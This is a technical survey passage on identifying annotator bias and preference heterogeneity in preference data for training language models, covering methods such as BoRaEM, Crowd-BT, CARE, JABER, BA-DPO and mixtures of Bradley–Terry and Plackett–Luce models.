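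In that dataset, 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older, and the researchers knew the people's real ages. BoRaEM ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, and plain Bradley–Terry ordered 79.01% correctly. The small gain is not surprising because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with a large age gap. In a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, BoRaEM scored 69.59% and Bradley–Terry scored 68.04%.

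The differences grew when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to the face data, making up as much as 44% of all workers. Some spammers voted at random, some always chose the same side and some reversed the correct answer. BoRaEM still performed well, while plain Bradley–Terry got much worse. But when simulated workers were merely careless and data were scarce, plain Bradley–Terry did better because it estimates fewer parameters.

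Two earlier models treat unreliable workers as a mixture. In Crowd-BT, from 2013, a worker follows the Bradley–Terry probabilities with probability $\beta_s$ and the reversed ones otherwise. If one item's reward is higher than the other's by $g$, worker $s$ picks it with probability

$$\beta_s\,\sigma(g) + (1-\beta_s)\,\sigma(-g).$$

A Crowd-BT worker with $\beta_s = 0.8$ and a BoRaEM worker with competency 0.57 both choose the better item 64% of the time when the reward gap is 1. When the gap is 5, the BoRaEM worker is right about 95% of the time and the Crowd-BT worker only about 80%. Crowd-BT therefore suits annotators who misread the instructions or click the wrong button, while BoRaEM suits those who see differences less clearly. Crowd-BT had the best score on the reading passages, 70.02%, but according to Shejole and colleagues, it has no theoretical guarantees and needs pairs with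 known answers to set its starting values.

In the 2019 model Factor-BT, a worker either judges the items on their merits or responds to irrelevant features of the task, such as an item's position on the screen. The developer has to list these features. Factor-BT scored 79.16% on the faces and 69.47% on the passages.

Chatbot users who pick between two answers to their own question are a harder case, since no two of them judge the same pair. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose always generating the two answers with two different models, A and B. If attentive users prefer A's answer with average probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ between 0 and 1 picks A with probability

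$$\tfrac12 + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac12).$$

A user who picks A 60% of the time could be fully attentive with $\mu = 0.6$, or mostly careless, with $\eta = 0.2$ and $\mu = 1$. Cai and Li distinguish these cases by assuming that $\mu$ is the same for all users and that the developer knows it, for example from a few dozen comparisons by experts. Their model excludes contrary users, and a developer using it would mistake someone who really likes B's answers for a careless user.

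### Annotators who share a bias

All of these methods fail if annotators make the same mistakes for the same reason. If every annotator perceives longer answers as better by the same amount, BoRaEM's formula fits the comparisons perfectly with the perceived reward in place of the intended one. Dawid–Skene can fail in the same way.

Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in half of the pairs, and three annotators each pick it 90% of the time. In the other half, the better answer is shorter, and they each pick it 30% of the time. Their votes are independent once we know which answer is better and which is longer. Each annotator then picks the better answer in 60% of all pairs and the longer answer in 80%.

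Two of these annotators agree in 82% of pairs where the better answer is longer and in 58% of pairs where it is shorter. Overall, they agree in 70% of pairs, which gives a correlation of 0.4. The formula for three annotators then gives each a squared reliability of 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 0.4, which corresponds to an accuracy of 82%. The votes are consistent with this estimate, because three independent annotators who were right 82% of the time would produce all eight voting patterns with exactly the same frequencies.

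For each pair, the model recovers the class that most annotators chose, which is the longer answer in 88% of pairs and the better answer in 59%. Adding more annotators of the same kind makes this worse. With a hundred of them, the majority would choose the longer answer almost every time, and so the better one in only half of the pairs.

With a fourth annotator, the developer could just detect that two classes are too few, because all four annotators would agree in 45.2% of pairs, while the two-class model would predict 44.5%. The developer could then allow four classes, one for each combination of "better" and "longer". Five annotators whose habits differ enough would be sufficient to identify the four classes, but not which combination each class represents. If we exchange the words "better" and "longer" throughout the example, every voting pattern keeps its probability, but the annotators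 are now right 80% of the time and have a slight preference for length. The developer can find out which description is true by counting words, but has no such check for a shared bias that nobody has thought to measure.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, address this naming problem for language models that act as judges. Their method separates the judges' scores into several hidden factors, one for quality and the others for shared biases. They usually treat the factor behind the strongest shared variation among the judges as quality. In the example above, this rule would choose length. When it is doubtful that the strongest shared variation reflects quality, they suggest using a small set of answers that people have rated as an anchor.

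Zhao and colleagues tested this with 11 to 20 small and medium-sized models as judges. Dawid–Skene was less accurate than a majority vote on three of six classification and preference datasets. On one of them, it matched the human labels 55% of the time, compared with 70% for the majority vote and 78% for the better of CARE's two versions. One of those versions was the most accurate method on five of the six datasets, so the strongest shared factor often tracks quality. But on a dataset of preferences between forum answers, the version that relies most directly on this rule scored 54%, below the majority vote's 63%.

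### Checking a label when judges may share a bias

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (*JABER*, November 2026) consider a developer who must decide whether to trust an existing label for a pair. The developer can accept the label, ask another human or AI judge to inspect it, get a new label, pay for a more reliable final judgment, or give up. Each further check costs money, and several judges may approve a wrong label because they all like long answers.

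Their method keeps track of two unknowns together: whether the label is correct and which shared biases are active. The log-odds that a judge supports the label are

$$\pm w + \sum_k \varphi_k\,\xi_k\,r_k.$$

The value of $w$ is positive if the label is correct and negative if it is wrong, so a larger $w$ means a more discerning judge. For each bias $k$, $\xi_k$ is 1 if the bias is active and 0 if not. The number $r_k$ measures how strongly a visible cue, such as length, favours the label, and $\varphi_k$ measures how sensitive this kind of check is to the bias.

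Yang and colleagues assume that the biases stay the same throughout the checks on one item, and that judgments are independent given whether the label is correct and which biases are active. The developer must also know $w$, every $\varphi_k$, and the initial probabilities that the label is correct and that each bias is active. These requirements are much stronger than those of Dawid–Skene, which estimates error rates from the votes.

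Suppose the label is wrong and an active bias adds $d$ to the log-odds of support. If $d$ is greater than $w$, a developer who treats the judgments as independent will eventually become certain, after enough inspections, that the wrong label is correct. If $d$ is exactly $2w$, a wrong label with the bias has log-odds of $-w + 2w = w$, the same as a correct label without it, so no number of inspections can distinguish the two cases. A developer who starts out 60% sure of the label and thinks the bias is 30% likely will end up 78% sure after unlimited inspections, whichever of the two cases is true.

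A different kind of check can separate the intended preference from the bias if it has a different ratio of bias sensitivity to discernment. Asking for a new label may therefore help when more inspections do not.

In simulations with two possible biases, a high penalty for errors and a starting label that was right half of the time, JABER accepted a wrong label in 4.5% of cases, compared with 15.2% for a version that assumed independent judgments. When the penalty was lower, JABER accepted more wrong labels than that version (26.4% against 22.1%) but had a lower total loss, which is what it minimizes. These simulations generated judgments from JABER's own formula with known parameters, so they show what the method gains when its assumptions are true.

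Yang and colleagues also tested JABER with real language models on 40 factual claims, giving the judges a shared background text that was sometimes misleading. *The Hobbit* came out on 21 September 1937. One claim denied this, and the starting label correctly rejected the claim. The background text gave the date as 22 September, and both an inspection and a new label then wrongly supported the claim. JABER estimated a 76% probability that the new label was correct, but still requested a final judgment from a model that had not seen the text, and that model restored the right label.

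JABER made no errors on the 40 claims, while the version that assumed independence made one. That difference is too small to mean much, and an order of checks fixed in advance did as well as JABER. The test also depended on a final judge that the misleading text could not reach.

The same paper examines existing judgments from LLMBar, a dataset that compares AI judges' choices with human preferences. In its deliberately difficult part, further judgments supported the first choice 68.8% of the time when that choice was correct and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong. Asking again therefore gave almost no information about whether the first choice was correct, and accepting that choice was cheaper than paying for more judgments.

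## One visible attribute that all annotators favour

Some biases that annotators share are towards features a program can measure, such as length or bullet points. The intended preference is the developer's ordering of answers by quality, in which length counts only as far as it makes an answer better. If the developer knows who made each judgment and how often each annotator would choose each answer, the comparisons determine how much more one annotator favours length than another, but not how much of their shared taste for length is bias.

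### A bias parameter for each annotator

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, a paper from September, start from BARP, a 2024 extension of the Bradley–Terry model for rankings by biased judges. Let $\delta(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Annotator $k$ adds a fixed amount $\theta_k$ to the reward of every answer that has it:

$$P_k(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) + \theta_k\,\delta(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \theta_k\,\delta(x,y_2)\big).$$

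A negative $\theta_k$ means the annotator dislikes the attribute. The bias cancels if both answers have the attribute or neither does, so only mixed pairs, in which exactly one answer has it, carry information about $\theta_k$.

BARP estimates a reward for each item and a bias for each judge. BA-DPO, short for bias-adjusted DPO, does the same while training a language model. As in DPO, the reward difference $u$ between a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ comes from the language model's own probabilities. The likelihood of all the judgments is

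$$\prod_i \sigma\big(u_i + \theta_{k_i}\,[\delta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - \delta(x_i,y_{l,i})]\big).$$

Training adjusts the language model and the biases together. If an annotator who likes long answers picks the long one, the bias already explains part of that choice, so the model learns less from it, whereas it learns more when the same annotator picks the short answer. After training, the developer discards the biases and keeps the language model. BA-DPO is ordinary DPO when every $\theta_k$ is fixed at zero.

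### Why the shared part stays open

Suppose Ana and Ben both judge a long answer against a short one. Ana chooses the long answer 82% of the time and Ben 62% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.5 and 0.5. If the long answer's reward is higher by $g$, the model requires

$$g + \theta_{\text{Ana}} = 1.5, \qquad g + \theta_{\text{Ben}} = 0.5.$$

There are two equations and three unknowns, and many explanations fit exactly:

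| Quality gap $g$ | Ana's bias | Ben's bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −1 |

The answers may be equally good, and both annotators may like length for its own sake. Or the long answer may be better by 1, with Ana overrating length a little and Ben underrating it. Ana's bias is 1 higher than Ben's in every row. A third annotator would add one equation and one more unknown, which is that annotator's own bias.

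Ferrara and colleagues prove that this is the only new ambiguity, whatever the rewards are, as long as enough annotators have judged the same pairs. Take two explanations that fit equally well, and write $dr$ and $d\theta_k$ for the changes in the rewards and biases from one to the other. Different log-odds always give different probabilities, so the log-odds of every judgment must stay the same:

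$$dr(x,y_1) - dr(x,y_2) + d\theta_k\,[\delta(x,y_1) - \delta(x,y_2)] = 0.$$

If $y_1$ is long and $y_2$ is short, the bracket equals 1, so

$$dr(x,y_1) - dr(x,y_2) = -d\theta_k.$$

The left side doesn't depend on the annotator. Everyone who judged this pair must therefore have the same $d\theta_k$.

Now suppose Ana and Ben both judged one mixed pair, and Ben and Carla both judged another. Then Ana's and Ben's biases must change by the same amount, and so must Ben's and Carla's. An annotator pool is connected if chains like this link all its members. In a connected pool, every bias changes by the same amount, $-c$, so every difference $\theta_k - \theta_j$ stays the same.

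Putting $-c$ back into the equation shows that the long answer gains exactly $c$ relative to the short one in every mixed pair, while reward differences in all other pairs stay the same. Conversely, raising the reward of every long answer by $c$ and lowering every $\theta_k$ by $c$ changes no log-odds, because the two changes cancel. The mean bias can therefore take any value.

When several people judge each pair, random assignment usually produces a connected pool, as the theorem requires. The InstructGPT comparisons would not meet this condition because most of them had only one judge, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that even the differences between annotators can be identified.

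The theorem allows length to be worth more on some prompts than on others. If annotators choose the long answer more often when the user asks for a tutorial than when the user asks for a date, the comparisons show that length is worth more in tutorials, though not how much it is worth in either case. But this assumes that each annotator has the same bias on every prompt. If people are also more easily impressed by length in tutorials, some of the apparent difference in worth is bias.

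The unidentified part of the annotators' bias is also the part that distorts the model's answers. A language model isn't told which annotator will judge its answer, so it can't tailor the answer to Ana's or Ben's individual taste, but it can satisfy a taste they share by writing longer answers. In DPO's exact solution, raising the reward of long answers by $c$ multiplies the model's odds of giving the long version by $e^{c/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly DPO penalises moving away from the starting model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the BA-DPO experiments, the odds implied by the top two rows of the table differ by a factor of about 22,000.

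### The same problem in educational testing

Test designers have long faced this ambiguity. If one group of pupils does worse than another, its members may know less, or the questions may be unfair to them. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, review methods for telling these explanations apart and show that the responses alone aren't enough. Raising a group's average ability and making every question correspondingly less favourable to that group leaves all the responses as likely as before. An annotator corresponds to a question, and a long answer to a pupil in the group.

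The usual remedy is an anchor, a question that the designers know to be fair. Wallin and Huang illustrate what happens if the designers choose an unfair question as the anchor. In their example, five questions favour a group by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If the designers assume the fifth is fair, the estimates become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and the group's estimated ability rises by 0.8. The three fair questions now look biased against the group, and the fit to the responses is unchanged.

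When designers can't identify any fair question, they can assume that most are fair and choose the explanation with the least total bias. In the example, this sets the median bias to zero and recovers the right values. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) prove in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* that the rule works in a simple version of their model whenever more than half of the questions are fair.

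For annotators, the corresponding assumption is that most of them don't care about length. A developer could then take the median of their log-odds as the quality gap. But this fails when all annotators favour length, which is the case that worries the developer. If five annotators have biases of 1, 1, 1, 1.6 and 1.8, the median includes 1 unit of bias on top of the quality gap.

### Two anchors and a choice of values

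Ferrara and colleagues propose two ways to set the level. One is to keep the attribute rate of the reference model, which is the language model before preference training. Training then leaves the odds between an answer with the attribute and its counterpart without it unchanged, and any preference for the attribute that all annotators share counts as bias.

BA-DPO ends up near this anchor by default, although its likelihood does not favour that outcome. The biases start at zero and the language model starts as the reference, but the biases have a much higher learning rate, so they absorb most of the shared taste first.

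The other anchor is a target rate that the developer states. If the model currently shows the attribute with probability $p$ and the developer wants $t$, the reward of the attribute has to change by

$$c = \beta\left[\log\frac{t}{1-t} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right].$$

This anchor suits an attribute with an obvious fair value. Suppose a model has to sign its answers with a name and picks a woman's name 96.7% of the time. To reach 50% with $\beta = 0.1$, the developer has to lower the reward of women's names by 0.34. Raising the annotators' biases by the same amount leaves the probability of every judgment unchanged.

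Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of anchor normative because the judgments fit all levels equally well. They see the reference model's rate as "an accident of pretraining", while a target rate is at least a decision that others can inspect. This seems right for names, since a developer who wants parity and one who wants to keep the reference rate can agree on every fact about the annotators. But for length, the missing information may be factual. Once the developer has said what a good answer is, there may be a fact about whether an extra paragraph makes an answer better, even though these annotators' comparisons can't establish it.

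### Names with planted biases

Ferrara and colleagues built a dataset called Signed-UltraFeedback to test the method against known biases. They took 7,177 pairs of answers from an existing preference dataset and signed most of the answers with names. The first names come from published studies of discrimination and suggest whether the writer is a woman or a man, and black or white. In a fifth of the pairs, both answers are the same text under two different names, so their quality is equal.

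Sixty simulated annotators then voted according to the BARP formula, four on each pair. Their biases towards women's names and towards black-coded names each averaged about 1, enough for the favoured name to win 73% of the time when the answers are equally good. One group of 20 annotators was slightly biased against black-coded names. The reference models chose each kind of name about equally often.

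After training, the probabilities of choosing each kind of name were as follows. The BA-DPO row is for the version with one bias per attribute, shared by all annotators.

| | Women's names, small model | Black-coded names, small model | Women's names, larger model | Black-coded names, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49.8% | 51.7% | 46.5% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 96.4% | 99.1% | 96.7% | 98.6% |
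| BA-DPO | 54.9% | 60.8% | 49.2% | 55.5% |

The small model has 0.5 billion parameters and the larger one 8 billion. BA-DPO removed between 81% and 95% of the shift that DPO caused, and an AI judge rated its answers about as highly as DPO's when the signatures were hidden. Group-DRO, a method that gives more weight to groups of annotators whom the model fits badly, removed only 4% to 18%. One would expect this, because a bias that everyone shares causes no disagreement between groups.

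In the small model, BA-DPO was less successful with the black-coded names because the annotators disagreed about them. Opposing votes partly cancel, so the log-odds of choosing the favoured name between identical texts were only 0.70, although the mean bias was 1.13. The single bias parameter settled at about 0.65, and some of the remaining bias went into the language model.

A version with a separate bias for each annotator produced nearly the same language model and also recovered the individual biases. Its estimates correlated with the planted values at 0.95 for women's names and 0.98 for black-coded names. Adding the same amount to every estimate would not change these correlations, so they test only the differences between annotators. The overall level of the estimates was also roughly right, but the experiment's design made the default anchor correct, because the names did not affect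 quality and the reference models were already close to balanced.

Ferrara and colleagues also tried the target anchor on small models that DPO had already biased. They had each model answer new prompts, made pairs that differed only in the name, and trained the model on every pair in both orders with a fixed offset added to the log-odds, which required no annotators. The offset from theory only reduced one model to 74% women's names and 75% black-coded names. After they calibrated the offset on that model, three models averaged 50% women's names and 47% black-coded names.

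BA-DPO can correct bias only on attributes that the developer declares. When Ferrara and colleagues declared the gender of the names but not their race, the trained model still chose black-coded names 98.6% of the time. It also chose women's names 83.6% of the time, so the correction removed only 28% of the declared bias. The model had concentrated on black women's names, so the undeclared racial bias kept much of the gender bias in place. This was a single training run, but the effect is far larger than the usual variation between runs.

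### Length with real annotators

MultiPref is a public dataset of judgments from 227 real annotators, with no planted biases and no known right length for an answer. Ferrara and colleagues found that when one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators preferred the longer one 73% of the time.

The small reference model wrote answers of 289 tokens (word pieces) on average. DPO raised this to 385 and BA-DPO to between 335 and 341, depending on the version. For the larger model, the averages were 310 for the reference, 378 for DPO and between 344 and 347 for BA-DPO. In both models, BA-DPO added about half as much length as DPO.

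This does not show that it removed half of the bias. The extra 50 tokens or so that remain in the small model's answers could reflect quality, if good answers tend to be longer, or they could reflect bias. An answer 1.4 times as long as its rival does not count as long, so the language model still learns any preference for length in such pairs. Even a full return to 289 tokens would not prove success, because the reference model had also learned from the answers that most annotators chose, which were more often the long ones.

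The amount BA-DPO removes also depends on training details unrelated to the annotators. BA-DPO can represent the individual biases as 227 separate numbers, or as a shared mean plus 227 deviations. Both versions can express the same biases and have the same best fits, but the mean moves more slowly in the version with separate numbers. That version removed only 17% of the lengthening, while the other removed about half. In one test on the names, quadrupling the language model's learning rate cut the share BA-DPO removed from 93% to 72% for women's names and from 84% to 55% for black-coded names.

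Ferrara and colleagues recognize that the token count can't show whether the model stopped in the right place, so they also check how often the reward implied by the trained model predicts annotators' votes on new pairs. A model that has learned to favour length should predict votes better when one answer is much longer than the other. In the small model, this advantage was 12.6 percentage points after DPO and at most 1.9 after BA-DPO. In the larger model, it fell from 9.5 points to between 3.4 and 4.6.

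This is good evidence that the reward relies less on length, but weak evidence that what it still measures is quality. In a closely related set of runs with the small model, DPO's reward predicted 64% of votes on pairs with a large difference in length and 52% on the others, while BA-DPO's predicted 53% and 52%. A reward that had learned nothing would also predict votes about equally well on both kinds of pair.

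Zero is not necessarily the right value either. If Ana and Ben's long answer is better by 1, the correct reward scores it higher and matches 72% of their votes on that pair. If the two answers are equally good, the correct reward gives them the same score. So the same unknown level determines whether an accurate reward should predict votes better on pairs that differ in length.

How the methods rank depends heavily on the measure. A version of DPO with a length penalty removed 77% of the small model's lengthening and 89% of the larger model's, more than BA-DPO did. But its reward was about 4 points worse at predicting votes on pairs that differed in length, which Ferrara and colleagues interpret as a reversed bias. With the penalty at its published strength, the small model's answers shrank to 138 tokens. After adjustment for length, 70% of them used Markdown, compared with 62% after ordinary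 DPO.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of shift as a general risk of correcting one bias at a time. In one of their experiments, a length penalty shortened a model's answers from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy unchanged.

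They also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or removes real quality. This holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every test answer, because the corrected model may write answers that the test set doesn't represent. Developers can tell these outcomes apart by measuring how the true reward and every other relevant bias change in the trained model's own answers. None of the 30 papers on bias correction that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported all of these measurements.

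The MultiPref experiments examine the trained models' answers but lack a measure of true reward. The AI judge's quality ratings can't serve as one, because its ratings of the larger models rose with the length of their answers. It gave DPO 6.5 and BA-DPO 6.1, and BA-DPO's lower score could reflect worse answers or just shorter ones. Ferrara and colleagues suggest collecting a small set of judgments from annotators known to have no bias towards length. For those annotators $\theta_k$ is zero, so their choices would show how length affects the true reward.

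## Hidden groups of annotators with different preferences

BA-DPO requires a record of who made each judgment. Suppose instead that the votes come from two groups of annotators with different preferences, and nobody records which person or group cast each one. The intended preference belongs to one group, say the annotators who follow the developer's instructions, while the other group also rewards length. If there are exactly two groups and they compare enough answers, unlimited votes almost always determine both groups' preferences, but they don't show which group followed the instructions.

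### Two groups behind one set of win rates

Let a share $p$ of the annotators have rewards $a_i$ and the rest have rewards $b_i$. If each vote comes from a randomly chosen annotator, then

$$P(y_i \text{ beats } y_j) = p\,\sigma(a_i - a_j) + (1-p)\,\sigma(b_i - b_j).$$

When two hidden groups of annotators each follow a Bradley–Terry model, their pooled comparisons follow a mixture of the two models, which rarely looks like a single Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half of the annotators give three answers rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half vote at random. The first answer beats the second 69% of the time, as does the second against the third, and the first beats the third 74% of the time. The log-odds are 0.80, 0.80 and 1.05, but under a single Bradley–Terry model the third would be the sum of the first two, 1.60. Mismatches of this kind contain information about the groups.

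The developer can find how many answers are needed by counting equations and unknowns. With $n$ answers there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair's win rate gives one equation. Each of the two groups has $n-1$ unknown rewards, because only differences matter, and the share $p$ is also unknown, for a total of $2n-1$ unknowns. Four answers give 6 equations for 7 unknowns, and five give 10 equations for 9 unknowns. Adding prompts with four answers each doesn't make up the shortfall, since each new prompt adds six equations and six unknowns. With two answers per prompt, the shortfall grows, because each new prompt adds one equation and two unknowns.

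*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) settles a long-open question by proving that a two-group mixture over at least five answers is generically identifiable. This means that, for almost all parameter values, the equations have only one solution, up to the order of the groups. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee this in general.

The proof replaces each reward with its exponential, a positive score, so that every win probability within a group becomes a ratio of scores. Multiplying out the denominators gives polynomial equations. The true groups are one solution and the same groups in reverse order are another, so the remaining step is to show that there are no others.

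A system of polynomial equations has the same number of complex solutions for almost all values of its parameters, so one can count them in a single numerical example, as long as that example isn't an exception. For example, $(1-tx)x=0$ has two solutions for every $t$ except 0, where it has only one. To rule out such an exception, Zhang and colleagues compute a Gröbner basis, an equivalent set of equations that is easier to solve, and check that none of its coefficients vanish in their example. In that example, 30% of annotators give five answers the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and 70% give them 1, 8, 9, 3 and 2. The algebra program Magma finds exactly two solutions, so almost every two-group mixture over five answers has exactly two. For each further answer, the equations for its two new scores reduce to linear ones.

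*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) reports a toy experiment in which a model given the right two-annotator structure recovered both annotators' preferences without a record of who had voted. The theorem covers only two groups. With three, five answers give 10 equations for 14 unknowns, and the developer would need seven answers to have at least as many equations as unknowns.

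It also allows exceptions. Suppose A and B argue at length for opposite sides of a political question, while C, D and E are short and neutral. Everyone gives the short answers a reward of 0. Here are two explanations of the annotators' votes:

- they disagree about length, so half give both A and B a reward of 2, and half give both −2;
- they disagree about politics, so half give A a reward of 2 and B −2, and half do the reverse.

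Under either explanation, the annotators split evenly on every pair. The numbers follow an example in Zhang and colleagues' appendix. That example works for a reward of any size, so infinitely many mixtures have this problem. The paper treats these mixtures as special cases that one may ignore in practice. Two groups of exactly equal size with exactly opposite tastes would be a coincidence, but if the groups are close to that, the developer needs very many votes to tell the explanations apart.

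### Rankings and several votes by one person

We can tell whether annotators disagree about length or politics if each provides a little more than one comparison. Suppose each annotator picks the best of A, B and C. If they disagree about length, those who dislike long answers pick C 79% of the time and the others pick it 6% of the time, so C wins 43% of the time overall. If they disagree about politics, nearly everyone has a favourite among A and B, so C wins only 12% of the time.

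Two votes from the same annotator can also show what annotators disagree about. Suppose each annotator compares C with A and then C with B. If the annotators disagree about length, each chooses C both times or neither time in 79% of cases, compared with only 21% if they disagree about politics. A developer who shuffles the votes and discards the names cannot detect this difference, because C wins half of all comparisons either way.

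Kruskal's condition also applies when each person votes on three pairs of answers. The hidden class is then the annotator's group, and each pair of answers takes the place of a clinician in the Dawid–Skene model. If many people judge the same three pairs, the votes determine the groups' shares and each group's win rates, but not which group is which. This requires that the two groups differ on all three pairs and that a person's votes be independent given their group. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies the more basic question of whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people.

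A ranking also links several comparisons by one person. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. An annotator picks the best answer with probability proportional to its score $\theta$, then the best of those left, and so on. For three answers,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ y_3) = \frac{\theta_1}{\theta_1+\theta_2+\theta_3}\cdot\frac{\theta_2}{\theta_2+\theta_3}.$$

There are 24 ways to rank four answers, so rankings of four give 23 independent frequencies for the same 7 unknowns. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that two groups are then identifiable without any exceptions. For $k$ groups, exceptions exist whenever there are fewer than $2k$ answers. Generic identifiability requires much less. With $m \ge 6$ answers it holds for up to

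$$\left\lfloor \frac{m-2}{2} \right\rfloor !$$

groups, which is six groups for nine answers. If a developer splits a ranking of nine answers, like some of those behind InstructGPT, into separate comparisons and forgets that they came from one person, much of the information about groups disappears.

These limits are easy to overlook. An earlier study sorted Irish voters into four blocs using their rankings of five candidates. Zhao, Piech and Xia point out that four groups are not identifiable from rankings of five candidates, and that their generic result doesn't cover this case either. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the rankings equally well, though their paper doesn't show that one does.

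Annotators don't have to rank every answer. According to *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019), two groups are identifiable without exceptions if people name their top three answers in order, or if some people name their top two and others compare pairs. Combining pairwise comparisons with a single favourite from the whole list is not enough to rule out exceptions.

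### Pairwise votes when tastes vary freely

Annotators may not fall into a few groups at all. In the random-coefficient logit model, which dates from 1980 and is common in research on transport and marketing, everyone can have different tastes. The developer lists the features of each answer, $\psi(x,y)$, such as its length and accuracy. A person's reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the weights $\beta$ vary across the population with an unknown distribution $f$:

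$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \int \sigma\big(\beta^\top[\psi(x,y_1)-\psi(x,y_2)]\big)\, f(\beta)\,d\beta.$$

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) prove that $f$ is not identifiable from one pairwise vote per person, even with infinitely many people. If half of the population has weights $\beta$ and the other half $-\beta$, the votes on every pair split evenly, whatever $\beta$ is. But $f$ becomes identifiable if each person instead picks the best of three answers, provided the features vary enough and some milder conditions hold. This result relies on a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and colleagues.

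The counterexample is consistent with the two-group theorem because the theorem establishes only generic identifiability, which allows rare exceptions. The exception here is the same kind of cancellation as the one between length and politics, and one such case is enough to make $f$ unidentifiable.

Such cases are rare with two groups but not when tastes vary freely. Suppose 20% of annotators care only about length, and half of them like it as much as the other half dislike it. Together they split evenly on every pair. Every win rate would stay the same if they disagreed about formality in the same way instead, or had no preferences. The same replacement works whenever a population includes people with exactly opposite weights, which is likely if tastes vary widely.

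This ambiguity arises only if the opposites disagree about every feature. If the developer can assume that everyone values accuracy at least a little, nobody has an exact opposite, and the ambiguity disappears. *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Escanciano, 2020) lists several econometric papers that give sufficient conditions for identification from choices between two options. So three-way choices are one solution, but not always necessary.

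Identification fails more completely in the model from *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025). Each answer's reward varies across people according to a normal distribution, and the rewards of different answers can be correlated. For instance, people who like A may also tend to like B. The paper proves that with three or more answers, for every choice of means and correlations, infinitely many others produce the same pairwise win rates. There are no exceptions because $n$ answers leave $n-2$ more unknowns than pairs. However, asking people to choose the best of three answers identifies everything except the usual zero point and scale.

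Three-way choices are not enough to identify the mix of preferences without such a model of tastes. *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* (Sher, Fox and colleagues, 2011) doesn't use features and allows any mix of preference orderings. Under those conditions, even choices from many different sets of options only partially identify the mix.

The results fit together once we set out what each one assumes:

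| Result | Differences between annotators | Answers | Data from each person | Identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Two groups | At least five, no features | One pairwise vote | Generically |
| Zhao, Piech and Xia | Two groups | At least four, no features | One full ranking | Yes |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Any distribution of weights | Known features that vary enough | One pairwise vote | No |
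| Chidambaram and colleagues | Any distribution of weights | Known features that vary enough | One choice among three | Yes |
| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | Correlated normal rewards | At least three, no features | One pairwise vote | No |
| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | Correlated normal rewards | At least three, no features | One choice among three | Yes |

Chidambaram and colleagues also propose an algorithm, EM-DPO, which can work with pairwise votes because it uses several from each annotator and assumes a finite number of types. It trains one copy of the language model for each type. It uses how well each copy explains an annotator's votes to calculate the probability that the annotator belongs to each type. It then retrains each copy, weighting each annotator's votes by these probabilities, and repeats the process. The developer needs to know which votes came from the same person,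 but not which type that person is.

### Irregular identification

Even when the distribution of tastes is identifiable, some facts about it are very hard to estimate. One is the share of annotators who favour length, meaning those whose weight on length is above zero. This share is 100% if everyone has a weight of 0.05 and 0% if everyone has a weight of −0.05, but the win rates in the two cases barely differ. An answer that is one unit longer than an otherwise equal one wins 51.2% of the time in the first case and 48.8% in the second. With weights of 0.005 and −0.005, the shares would still be 100% and 0%, but the win rates would be 50.1% and 49.9%.

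Econometricians call such a quantity irregularly identified, meaning that it is identifiable but its Fisher information is zero (Escanciano, 2018, *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information*). Fisher information measures how much information an observation provides about a quantity. When it is positive, the error of a good estimate typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data halves it. When Fisher information is zero, no regular estimator (roughly, one that behaves stably when the truth changes slightly) can achieve that rate. The error may shrink much more slowly, and estimates are likely to be unstable.

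Escanciano proves that this happens in the random-coefficient logit model if the distribution of weights may have any shape, both for the share of people below any given weight and for quantiles such as the median weight. To estimate a share at the usual rate, we would need a score, computed from each person's choices, whose expected value is 1 for people in the share and 0 for everyone else. But choice probabilities change smoothly with a person's weights, so the expected score must too, and it can't jump from 0 to 1 at a cutoff such as zero.

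Assuming a few distinct types restores the usual rate, because the developer no longer has to distinguish people with almost the same tastes. Escanciano notes that this assumption may be too strong. If tastes vary continuously, a developer who assumes two groups may get stable estimates of groups that don't exist.

### Which group holds the intended preference?

In all these mixture models, identifiability is defined only up to relabeling the groups. If 70% of annotators have rewards $a$ and 30% have rewards $b$, the probability of every vote is the same whichever group we call the first. Zhao and Xia set this "label switching" aside, as is usual in research on mixtures. It doesn't matter if the aim is only to describe a population, but a developer who wants the intended preference has to choose a group.

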